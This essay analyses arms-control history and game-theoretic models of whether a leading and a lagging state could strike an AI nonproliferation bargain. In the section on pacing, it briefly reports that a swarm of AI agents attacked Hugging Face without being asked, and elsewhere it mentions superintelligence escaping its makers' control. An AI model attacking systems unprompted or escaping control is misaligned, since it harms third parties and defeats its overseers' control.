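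The naval treaties collapsed because the politics behind them had changed, not because of secret cheating. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) reproduces a commentary arguing that relations in the Far East had to improve before arms could be limited. By 1936 Japan had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations. Governments had also come to think that building warships helped their economies, and the tonnage ratio had become a measure of national status. France had seen the status problem early, declaring when it ratified the treaty in 1923 that the tonnage figures did not express the relative importance of each country's maritime interests.

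The Americans and British did little to save the treaties because they expected to win a naval arms race. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison later blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Many Japanese concluded after the war that their country had prospered under the limits and might have done better to keep them. Both views are plausible. The stronger powers had made a real concession, and Japan was unwise to give it up.

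### Ceilings for two superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union were more evenly matched. The American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* traces their first serious interest in arms control to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Ten years later, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements. One froze missile launchers for five years at unequal levels, with 1,054 on land for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept fewer because it had more bombers, which the freeze did not cover, and was fitting several warheads to each missile. The freeze hardly restrained the United States, which had no plans to build more launchers.

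The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, did restrain the United States. It let each side defend only two sites, with 100 interceptors at each, when the Americans had been planning a much larger network. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that the Nixon administration combined them in this treaty. The treaty served stability most clearly, since a side that could not shoot down a retaliatory strike could not hope to get away with striking first.

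Later agreements set equal ceilings and lowered them. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, but the US Senate never approved it. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. New START cut this to 1,550 deployed warheads. By then Russia's economy was far smaller than America's, but its arsenal was still about as large, so equal numbers suited both.

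Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, attribute the START agreements to diminishing returns. Once each side could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, an extra warhead was worth little. They add that the NPT helped, since more nuclear states would have meant more threats to counter. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

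New START ended without either side formally withdrawing. As CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts, the Biden administration and Russia extended it in 2021 for five years, the maximum the treaty allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

### Unequal cuts in 1987

Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union was stronger in this class of weapon, but it had good reasons to accept the larger cut. American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while Soviet missiles of similar range mainly threatened America's allies. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to reduce military spending. And both countries kept longer-range missiles that could reach the same targets.

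The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014 but did not leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty until August 2019. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that American governments typically keep to agreements long after their opponents have stopped. The five-year delay fits that complaint, but the United States also objected that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build the missiles it banned.

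### Did the strong states have substitutes?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. If they are right, these treaties are weak precedents for AI, because frontier AI has no substitute.

The ban on biological weapons is the best example of strong states limiting themselves by treaty, although they gave up little by accepting it. President Nixon renounced the American arsenal in 1969, and the convention of 1972 extended the ban to every party. The United States and Britain still had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought that germ weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect" to the hydrogen bomb. Germs could also infect the side that used them. The ban even favoured the strong by discouraging poorer states from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

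The Soviet Union fits this claim less well. Despite having plenty of nuclear weapons, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, so its planners evidently did not regard biological and nuclear weapons as interchangeable. This doesn't refute the claim, because the Soviet Union did not restrain itself, but it suggests that a ban without inspections bound mainly states that had already lost interest in the weapon.

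Missile defence is a harder test because it had no true substitute. The threat of retaliation may deter an attack, but only a defence can stop a missile already in flight. Emery-Xu and colleagues answer that the defences available in 1972 would not have changed the strategic balance, that the treaty limited deployment, and that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look viable.

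This answer is only partly convincing. Besides limiting deployment, Article V of the ABM Treaty prohibited developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The two governments would have had little reason to include that clause if they had been sure the technology would never matter. By the time the United States left the treaty in 2002, the Soviet Union was gone and Washington was worried about North Korea and Iran. Two decades later, the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, well below what the treaty had allowed at a single site. So for 30 years two major powers restricted a technology that had no good substitute, although they doubted it would work well.

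Battleships come closest to a counterexample. Most admirals in 1922 still regarded them as the core of sea power, and the leading navies limited their number, size and guns. But those navies kept hundreds of thousands of tons of battleships and could still build cruisers and submarines.

It is hard to imagine evidence that would refute the claim that strong states give up only weak or replaceable weapons, because almost any weapon a state has given up can look that way afterwards. It seems right to say, more modestly, that strong states have limited weapons when they had another way to do the same job, when more of the same weapon would add little, or when they doubted that it would work. Substitutes also mattered in the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

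None of these conditions clearly holds for frontier AI today. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow that the value of taking further risks may level off once developers can build systems that reliably do what they intend. The biological case also suggests that governments that feared losing control of a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, would have a reason to stop even without a substitute. A lack of precedent is not decisive, since, as Finke points out, the IAEA's inspections were unprecedented when states accepted them.

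### The danger of letting inspectors in

Rivals that want to limit their arms still have to check each other's compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why states seldom agree to limits when arms races are so expensive. A state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors look everywhere, but the inspectors would then also see things the state needs to keep secret.

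In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. Let *p* be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *d* the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. The programme costs *k* per period. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be if it succeeded than if it were caught and punished, and *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay as long as

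(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

The right side is the expected profit from cheating for one period. The left side is the largest reward that the other state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that the cheat loses it. The cheat loses the reward if its programme succeeds and the new weapon becomes known, or if the other state detects the programme first.

Weapons that are more valuable or quicker to build need closer monitoring. Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 20, *k* is 1, *G* is 150 and a programme has a 10 per cent chance of success. The expected profit from cheating is then 14, so the chance of exposure has to be at least 70 per cent, and the watching state must detect about two in three unfinished programmes. If *G* were 70, it would need to detect only 22 per cent of them. If *G* stayed at 150 and the chance of success rose to 12 per cent, it would need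 to detect 83 per cent.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. If inspectors learn too much about a country's weak points, the other side may prefer to exploit this knowledge rather than keep the agreement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. In their online appendix, they find that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

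Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspections thorough enough to show that the programmes had stopped would have exposed his security arrangements to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Many scholars have explained Iraq's behaviour as an attempt to keep Iran uncertain about its weapons, but Coe and Vaynman cite captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss the danger of inspections to the regime.

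The same trade-off helps explain why the naval powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could do most of the checking. The Washington treaty required each party to report the dates and dimensions of its new ships but had no inspections. A factory that made civilian planes, by contrast, could quickly switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on aircraft. Britain refused to admit them, partly for fear that they would discover how low its military stocks were, which its First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

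In the Cold War, satellites monitored missiles as spies had once monitored battleships. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman argue that the similar SALT I talks succeeded because satellites could by then monitor missile silos. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were smaller and mobile, so that treaty needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides instead agreed to allow access to only one production facility, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

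This theory explains which weapons states limited better than it explains how long the limits lasted. Good monitoring can't preserve an agreement that one side no longer wants. Japan left the naval treaties openly, and the United States left the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of cheating. Weisiger (2024) makes a related point in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, arguing that the reasons adversaries negotiate at all deserve attention before the mechanics of enforcement.

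### Battleships, aircraft factories and data centres

A large AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship under construction, but its purpose is as ambiguous as an aircraft factory's. The same chips can serve hospitals, train a frontier model or search for flaws in an enemy's software. A limit on the number of chips or the size of data centres might therefore need little inspection, while a limit on their use would need a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend simple thresholds, such as a ban on all training above a set amount of compute, because inspectors would struggle to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

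Such a threshold would push developers towards better data and algorithms, much as the battleship limits pushed navies towards cruisers, but inspectors would find data and algorithms much harder to count than ships.

Inspections of AI would also expose unusually valuable secrets. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that counting the explosives in a depot doesn't make them less useful, whereas a cyberweapon loses most of its value once the enemy knows about it. The leading power would also have to worry that an inspector could learn how its best models were trained and take home enough to narrow the gap. But Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where sites are owned by civilian firms and hold few military secrets. That describes American AI today, but it would change if the armed forces took over the most advanced work.

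The sensor at the missile plant suggests a way to ease the trade-off. Inspectors might measure how much compute a data centre uses without seeing the model or its training data. Cryptography could help, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a rival would have to examine the monitoring technology closely before trusting it, and could then use what it learned to interfere with the system. A neutral inspectorate could keep the details from both sides, as long as neither side infiltrated it.

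The naval ratio shows that a treaty can openly record an unequal balance. But whether a ratio for AI seems generous depends on how the gap is measured. A 5:3 ratio in compute would allow China several times as much, relative to America's total, as it has now, while the same ratio in model capability might strike Beijing as an insult. The freeze on Pacific bases shows how negotiators can bridge such a difference, by having the stronger side accept a restriction on something the weaker side particularly fears.

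An AI agreement would also have to work faster. Japan had to give two years' notice to withdraw, which suited ships that took years to build. Finke recommends about four months for a limit on AI training, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken that long. He wants a short period in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up while the signatories are still bound. But short notice also leaves the remaining parties little time to respond when a member withdraws.

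## How large a gap lets a leader and a laggard strike a nonproliferation bargain

A leader that is far ahead has less reason to keep its promises, because the laggard's threat to restart its own programme weakens as the gap grows. But a laggard that is only just behind may not want a bargain, since it has a fair chance of winning. Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled these two pressures mathematically in *The IAEA Solution* and found that when the stakes of winning are high, a bargain may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

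Their paper is a preliminary working paper from July 2022. In 2026, GovAI, the research institute that published it, still listed it in *International institutions and agreements* with the 2022 date and no journal. The paper is still worth examining in detail because few models of technology races include both a changing gap and the chance to make a deal.

### The race and the bargain

In the model, two states build up AI knowledge, measured in discoveries. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research has a fixed chance of producing one discovery and a separate chance of causing a failure that harms both states, such as an accident or a tool that criminals exploit.

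Ordinary discoveries bring immediate benefits. The two states split the benefit of any discovery they both have, while the leader keeps the full benefit of any that only it has. One future discovery will be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that permanently changes the balance between them. Nobody knows how many discoveries it will take, but each new one at the frontier is equally likely to be the breakthrough. In every period after that, the state that got there first receives a prize and the other suffers a loss.

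| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| G | Gap, in discoveries | 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| δ | Value today of a benefit of 1 in the next period | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that one period of research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a new frontier discovery is the breakthrough | 0.1 |
| λφ | Expected harm to each state from one state's research in one period (size of a failure times its probability) | 0.25 |
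| α | Benefit of one discovery per period, split if both states have it | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's prize per period | 1 |
| κ | Loser's cost per period | 4 |

Without a deal, the two states may race until one wins, or one may drop out for good after falling too far behind. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader shares nothing when it reaches the breakthrough.

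If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share after a discovery, the bargain ends and the states permanently go back to racing. Game theorists call this kind of threat a grim trigger.

Under the bargain, the leader can be certain that it will win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Both suffer fewer failures because only the leader is experimenting.

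### Gaps of one, two and three discoveries

With the example's numbers, the leader makes a discovery every two and a half periods on average and reaches the breakthrough after about 25 periods. A permanent benefit of 1 per period, starting in the next period, is worth 19 today. Stafford and Trager plot only whether each state gains or loses by cooperating, but the values can be calculated from their rules. The table leaves out the benefits of knowledge a state already has.

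| Gap | Laggard accepts | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | Laggard refuses |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | Both accept |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | Leader refuses |

A laggard one discovery behind refuses the bargain because it would still win the race about 35 per cent of the time. At two discoveries behind, its chance falls to 24 per cent, which is too low to justify the research costs and extra failures that come with racing. It then accepts the bargain because its expected payoff is −2.4 with the deal and −4.7 without it, even though it still expects to lose the race and bear the consequences permanently.

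After each discovery, the leader chooses whether to share an older one or keep it to itself. Keeping it gains the leader about 8.6 in today's terms (half of 0.9 multiplied by 19), but also sets off a race. Because the leader has just moved ahead, the race starts with a gap one discovery wider than under the deal. The laggard would win 24 per cent of the time if the gap under the deal was one, 17 per cent if it was two and 12 per cent if it was three. Coming second costs the leader 5 per period, made up of the lost prize of 1 and the loser's cost of 4. The leader therefore shares when the gap under the deal is two, where the risk of losing is 17 per cent, but not when it is three, where the risk is 12 per cent.

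If losing costs only 1 per period instead of 4, both sides have less to fear from losing. The laggard accepts the deal even when it is one discovery behind, where the deal is worth 23.5 to it and racing is worth 21.0. But the leader refuses at that gap, because it gets 27.9 by withholding and 26.8 by sharing. It has even less reason to share at wider gaps, so no gap produces a bargain.

So higher stakes can make a deal easier, contrary to the common view that AI is too important for rivals to agree on. In the paper's example, this happens because the leader fears losing. A leader confident that it could accept second place would not be a reliable partner.

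### When a distant laggard drops out

How a very wide gap affects the states depends mainly on α, the benefit of ordinary discoveries. There are two thresholds for α, roughly 0.33 and 0.5 with the example's other numbers.

Below 0.33, a laggard with no hope of winning has no reason to do research, so it drops out without the leader having to give it anything. Between 0.33 and 0.5, a distant laggard would keep researching for the ordinary benefits, but the leader is willing to share technology to get it to stop, because it wants to avoid the failures the laggard would cause. In both ranges, a wide enough gap prevents a race, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect.

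When α is above 0.5, a leader that is far ahead gains more by keeping its discoveries than it loses from the laggard's failures. It will share only if it fears being overtaken, so the gap must be small enough to worry the leader and large enough to discourage the laggard. This is the "Goldilocks effect", which the example, with α at 0.9, illustrates. Stafford and Trager's conditions for it are that discoveries come often, each is unlikely to be the breakthrough, the stakes are high and ordinary benefits are in a middle range. They established these conditions partly by numerical calculation, not by proof alone. If ordinary benefits are higher still, both states won't accept the deal at any gap, so they race.

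AI is probably not in the lowest range. Companies and governments with little prospect of overtaking the American developers still spend heavily on their own models, presumably because even second-rate AI is useful. If so, countries in the third tier can't assume a leader will keep sharing with them out of fear. It would share only if it worried that their own programmes might lead to accidents or misuse. Stafford and Trager offer the NPT as a real example of the Goldilocks effect, though the treaty's history doesn't fit their model neatly.

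The two-discovery gap doesn't correspond to a particular number of months, because the paper doesn't say how long a period is. If two discoveries stood for the seven months between American and Chinese models, a period would last about six weeks. The discount factor would then mean that governments value a benefit a year away at less than two-thirds of the same benefit today, which seems very impatient. The example shows that a middling gap can matter, but it doesn't show whether seven months is a middling gap.

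The model also assumes that both states have the same chance of making a discovery, so the gap alone determines how likely the laggard is to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates two quantities that this assumption treats as one. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the laggard is now, while catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still stay ahead. The seven-month figure is a calendar lag. A short catch-up time gives a laggard leverage. China's small share of compute may lengthen its catch-up time, while the spread of American methods shortens it.

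### Why payments can unravel

A leader could offer money instead of technology. A single payment would not work, because the laggard can take it and go on racing. Regular payments look better, since the leader can stop them if the laggard cheats. But while the deal holds, the laggard's knowledge stands still and the leader's grows, so the threat that persuaded the leader to pay keeps weakening.

Suppose a laggard would give up racing once it was ten discoveries behind. The leader could then stop paying without setting off a race. The laggard expects this, so at nine behind, when the next discovery would end the payments, it starts racing while it still has some chance. The leader expects that too, so it may as well stop paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at seven, at six and so on, until neither side has any reason to sign. The landlord and the tenant have a similar commitment problem,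 but here the leader's temptation grows with every discovery.

Technology sharing avoids this because each transfer moves the laggard forward by as much as the leader has advanced. At the end of the tenth year, the laggard is no further behind than at the start, so the transfers that compensate it also let it keep enforcing the deal by threatening to race.

In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing and payment deals both hold for some parameter values, but only payment deals hold for others. Payments can last if discoveries come slowly, because a laggard may have many years of income ahead of it even if it expects the payments to stop eventually. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off. Discoveries in AI do come quickly, but it is much more doubtful that the breakthrough is far off. If it is close, a laggard has little to gain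 from a stream of older technology that will soon end.

They also mention API access, which lets a customer use a model online without holding a copy of it. They don't analyse this option, but it would probably have the same weakness as money. A country that only uses a leader's AI through an API learns much less about how to build its own, so its threat to race would weaken.

### Secret research and secret discoveries

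The model so far assumes that each state can see what the other is doing, but Stafford and Trager also consider two versions in which one side cannot observe the other at all.

In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. Openly using its secret discoveries would expose the cheating, as would any failure it causes. For some parameter values the laggard still gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, refuses the deal. For others the laggard is better off complying, because the breakthrough is so distant, or failures so likely or damaging, that a secret programme isn't worthwhile when it will get the leader's ordinary discoveries anyway.

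Stafford and Trager think a small amount of cheating might even help. A laggard might be readier to sign if it could keep a modest programme going, and the leader might tolerate a programme too small to win. Large-scale cheating would need chips, power and staff that the leader could probably detect. But it is optimistic to assume that a failure would expose the laggard, because a model could misbehave inside a closed laboratory without harming anyone outside it, and the leader would then learn nothing.

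In the other version, the leader can hide its discoveries. The laggard can no longer demand one old discovery for each new one, so the leader hands one over at fixed intervals. The gap now changes with the leader's luck, and a bad run can close it completely, leaving the leader with nothing to hand over when the next transfer is due. The laggard can't tell whether the leader has nothing to share or is withholding a discovery, so the deal collapses even though nobody has cheated. Sharing still works for some parameter values, mainly where discoveries and their benefits are in a middle range and the next discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough.

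Stafford and Trager argue that hidden discoveries matter less than they might seem, because a leader that conceals a discovery can't profit from it, and the laggard has already conceded the breakthrough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives more reason for concern. In its model of AI companies that agree to slow down together, a company's progress becomes visible only when it deploys its systems. A longer delay before deployment makes breaking the agreement more attractive, because the company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Similarly, a leader under a sharing agreement could keep to the schedule while moving so far ahead that the laggard's threat no longer mattered.

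### What the model leaves out

In this model, the leader researches at the same speed with or without a deal, and the breakthrough always benefits whoever gets it first. If superintelligence might escape its makers' control, a bargain that guarantees one state will build it removes only part of the danger. Stafford and Trager recognise this and say that a complete ban on some research may be better for humanity.

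The laggard has to give up the prize, which is a small concession for a country that had no prospect of winning but a huge one for China. The game also ends at the breakthrough, so the leader can't promise to share the prize afterwards, and the laggard can't negotiate over what the winner will do with it. A laggard with a real chance of winning would surely want to negotiate mainly over those terms.

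With only two players, there is also no third state to continue the race after the laggard drops out. A leader that had to keep several laggards out would worry about technology leaking from one to another, and each laggard would worry that another was cheating.

The states also cannot attack each other. Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a strong state that can go to war to stop a weaker one from getting the bomb but has only imperfect information about its progress. They found that the estimated time until the weaker state succeeds predicts preventive war better than the existence of its programme does. A middling gap therefore looks less safe, because a laggard close enough to make the leader share may also be close enough to tempt the leader into sabotage. The laggard might also strike first if it thought the leader was about to reach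 the breakthrough.

Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) analyse transfers of dual-use technology between a leader and a laggard that both arm themselves, another possibility that Stafford and Trager leave out. A laggard that received older AI for its hospitals might use it in its armed forces. The leader could then strengthen a rival's army while trying to slow the rival's laboratories.

### How the gap affects risk-taking

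*The IAEA Solution* assumes that failures occur at a fixed rate and that a state can reduce them only by not researching. In practice, a developer under pressure can test less and release sooner. Two related models let states choose how careful to be. In both, competition is usually calm when the gap is very wide, but their results differ when it is narrow.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), also a preliminary paper, models states that each decide when to deploy a risky technology. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to make, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait until it knows more. A disaster is the worst outcome for both states. Losing the race is less bad, and how bad depends on "enmity", the paper's term for both hostility between the states and the harm of coming second.

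If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too primitive to win with, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, the laggard deploys the technology at once, before learning how to make it safe. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because with more knowledge it could get the same performance from a version it understands better. The leader may respond to a reckless laggard by taking more risk itself, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

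Their other main finding is that making a technology safer can increase the total danger, because states become willing to deploy it sooner. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, both states deploy at full strength if doing so carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent the leader waits too. So a leader that gave a laggard partial safety knowledge, enough to cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent, could make a disaster more likely. This is less of a concern when enmity is higher, since hostile states may already be deploying their most powerful versions.

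Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give each state a single choice of how much performance to give up for safety. Consider the extreme case in which the state with even a slight advantage is certain to win, and both know the gap. As long as the gap is smaller than enmity, the chance of disaster is

1 − (gap ÷ enmity)

The model measures the gap in units of performance, where one unit is what a state gains by going from full safety to none. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.1 gives an 89 per cent chance of disaster and a gap of 0.6 gives 33 per cent. If the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader can choose full safety. These figures show how quickly a close race can push the leader to reduce safety, but they are not forecasts for AI.

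The two models disagree about close races largely because states can wait in one and not in the other. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, evenly matched states can hold off, each hoping to win later with a safer technology. In the other model, states can't wait, so one that is only just ahead cuts back on safety to avoid being overtaken. Which model fits AI better probably depends on how soon governments expect the breakthrough. They have a reason to wait if they expect years of further research, but not if they think the next AI model could decide the race.

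A bargain also depends on what each state knows about the gap. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would feel too far behind to compete. American planners believed they were behind, so they built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 the American total was over a thousand. Reliable information would have slowed that race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that secrecy can be safer when a small advantage almost guarantees victory, because two states that learn they are evenly matched will both cut back on safety.

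This makes a nonproliferation bargain harder, because negotiators need to know the size of the gap to tell whether a deal is possible. Stafford and Trager think such information does more good than harm while nobody knows exactly what the breakthrough requires, because it also lets each side respond to what the other does. That advantage shrinks as the remaining steps become clearer. Leaders and laggards would therefore do better to compare their positions early, while the breakthrough still seems distant and the laggard would still value a steady supply of older technology.

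## Whether unequal power favours nonproliferation over mutual restraint

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader never considers limiting itself. The only possible deal is one in which the laggard stops. Unequal powers may simply deal with each other in this way, and history gives the idea some support. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that, for powerful military technologies, the only multilateral option with a strong precedent is a nonproliferation regime combined with norms on use. The argument that unequal power pushes AI in the same direction has four premises:

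1. A leader that is far ahead gains little by limiting itself.
2. It can deny others the inputs they need to catch up.
3. Laggards have little to offer or withhold in exchange for limits on the leader.
4. Both sides know how large the gap is, so neither expects a better deal.

If all four hold, the only agreement a leader will sign is one that leaves it free to carry on.

### Slowing down on a seven-month lead

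The problem with the first premise is that a leader with a bigger lead can slow down for longer before anyone catches up. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive used this point as the basis for *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on developers to improve AI models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

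Amodei writes that if the democracies slow AI development by themselves, their pacing "will be limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* takes this passage as a starting point. Amodei expects Chinese projects to overtake the democracies if they slow down by more than that lead, so he wants it to be as large as possible. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists his proposed measures, which include restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and preventing smuggling, remote use of data centres and theft of model weights. He thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. They would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

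The present American lead is too short to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain before models reach critical levels of capability. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would be gone after 14 months, and the slowdown would have delayed American progress by only seven months. To gain a year or more, the United States would need a longer lead, or China would have to slow down too.

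If American companies slowed down, China might slow down too without agreeing to, because its developers would have less to copy. They distil American models, reuse methods that American companies have already tested, and pick up published or stolen ideas. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice their present lag, if their developers couldn't follow American companies so closely. ChinaTalk expects that American companies would lose part of their lead, but probably not all of it, if their compute or their use of AI in AI research were limited. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses proportionally less progress.

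Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, made a similar case for safety rules. It equated a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, and concluded that safety rules would shorten that lead too little to matter. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage higher, at roughly 16 to one. Deliberate pacing would shorten the lead much more than ordinary safety rules would, but the United States could probably do some of it and stay ahead.

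American politicians may never feel that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. From the policies they favoured, Qian concludes that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". ChinaTalk treats the American lead as a cushion, but David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, gave it as a reason to hurry. According to 80,000 Hours, he said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts". Trump has rejected calls to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The objection to the first premise is right about what the United States would lose by slowing down, but a government that always wants a longer lead will never think it can.

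### If denial worked, why bargain?

The second premise is that the leader can withhold what others need. Anthropic relies on this premise in a policy paper on two scenarios for 2028, arguing that America's main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. The usual objection is that others can get around restrictions by smuggling chips, renting data centres and copying models.

There is also a problem with the logic, because a nonproliferation bargain needs controls that are strict enough for the laggard to choose guaranteed access over its own programme, but leaky enough for the leader to want the laggard's cooperation. If denial worked perfectly, the leader would have no reason to offer the laggard anything to stay behind, so it would keep its controls and sign nothing. If denial didn't work at all, the laggard would have no reason to accept less than equality.

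A leader could also trade its controls for something else. If the United States expected its control of advanced chips to weaken over the next decade, it might offer to relax export controls now in exchange for Chinese limits on the most dangerous research. This would be mutual restraint if the United States accepted such limits as well. Amodei rules out this trade in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would then have to accept limits while remaining cut off from the best chips. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times had already described Amodei's original proposal as an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony".

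### What laggards can offer or withhold

China can retaliate in other markets. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Washington's main difficulty is holding China back without provoking it into further restricting exports of rare earths, which are used in precision-guided missiles, drones and other advanced products. In 2025 Trump reduced tariffs in return for a guaranteed supply of rare earths. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components. As of the September report, the Trump administration had not imposed sanctions on Chinese companies found to have systematically distilled American models. China's leverage has so far won it trade concessions but has not led the United States to accept limits on AI.

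China can also undermine a bargain between the United States and other countries. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models as open weights, and Kumari cites a report that Chinese open models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face last year. A government that had promised Washington not to build frontier AI could download a Chinese model only months behind the frontier. The United States therefore needs China's cooperation to keep other countries from getting frontier AI, and China can ask for something in return. China could also threaten to sabotage American AI projects.

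Countries in the third tier have much less to bargain with, but competition between the leaders helps them. According to NDTV, Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and Washington rushed to make a counteroffer. Egypt attracted this competition without needing a frontier AI programme. Such competition gives these countries leverage over price and access, but it would probably not persuade either power to limit its own AI. The non-nuclear states had similarly limited leverage when they got a disarmament article into the NPT but no deadline.

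### Bargaining without knowing the gap

The argument also assumes that the parties know who is ahead and by how much. Emery-Xu and colleagues use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" to explain why this matters. In the philosopher's thought experiment, people choose the rules of a society before they know their own place in it. Similarly, a state that doesn't know whether it will win an AI race has a reason to want limits on the race and protection for the loser. As it becomes more confident of winning, it may want fewer limits, or prefer rules that restrict who else can take part. Unequal power therefore favours nonproliferation mainly when the leader is confident of its position.

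Neither the United States nor China can be sure how far ahead or behind it is, because public tests measure the gap imperfectly. People also disagree about what a lead in AI models is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter.

However, uncertainty doesn't reliably produce restraint. In the missile race of the late 1950s, it encouraged a buildup instead. Qian sees a similar anxiety in Washington, where many people believe China is catching up even though evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. A state behind the veil of ignorance will choose limits only if it expects the other side to keep them. If it doesn't expect that, uncertainty gives it another reason to move faster.

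The argument from unequal power is therefore much stronger for Egypt than for China. Egypt has no frontier programme and could not make a leading country stop its own. China has an advanced programme, several means of retaliation and some prospect of catching up, so it has little reason to sign an agreement that limits only China.

### Feasible agreements and useful ones

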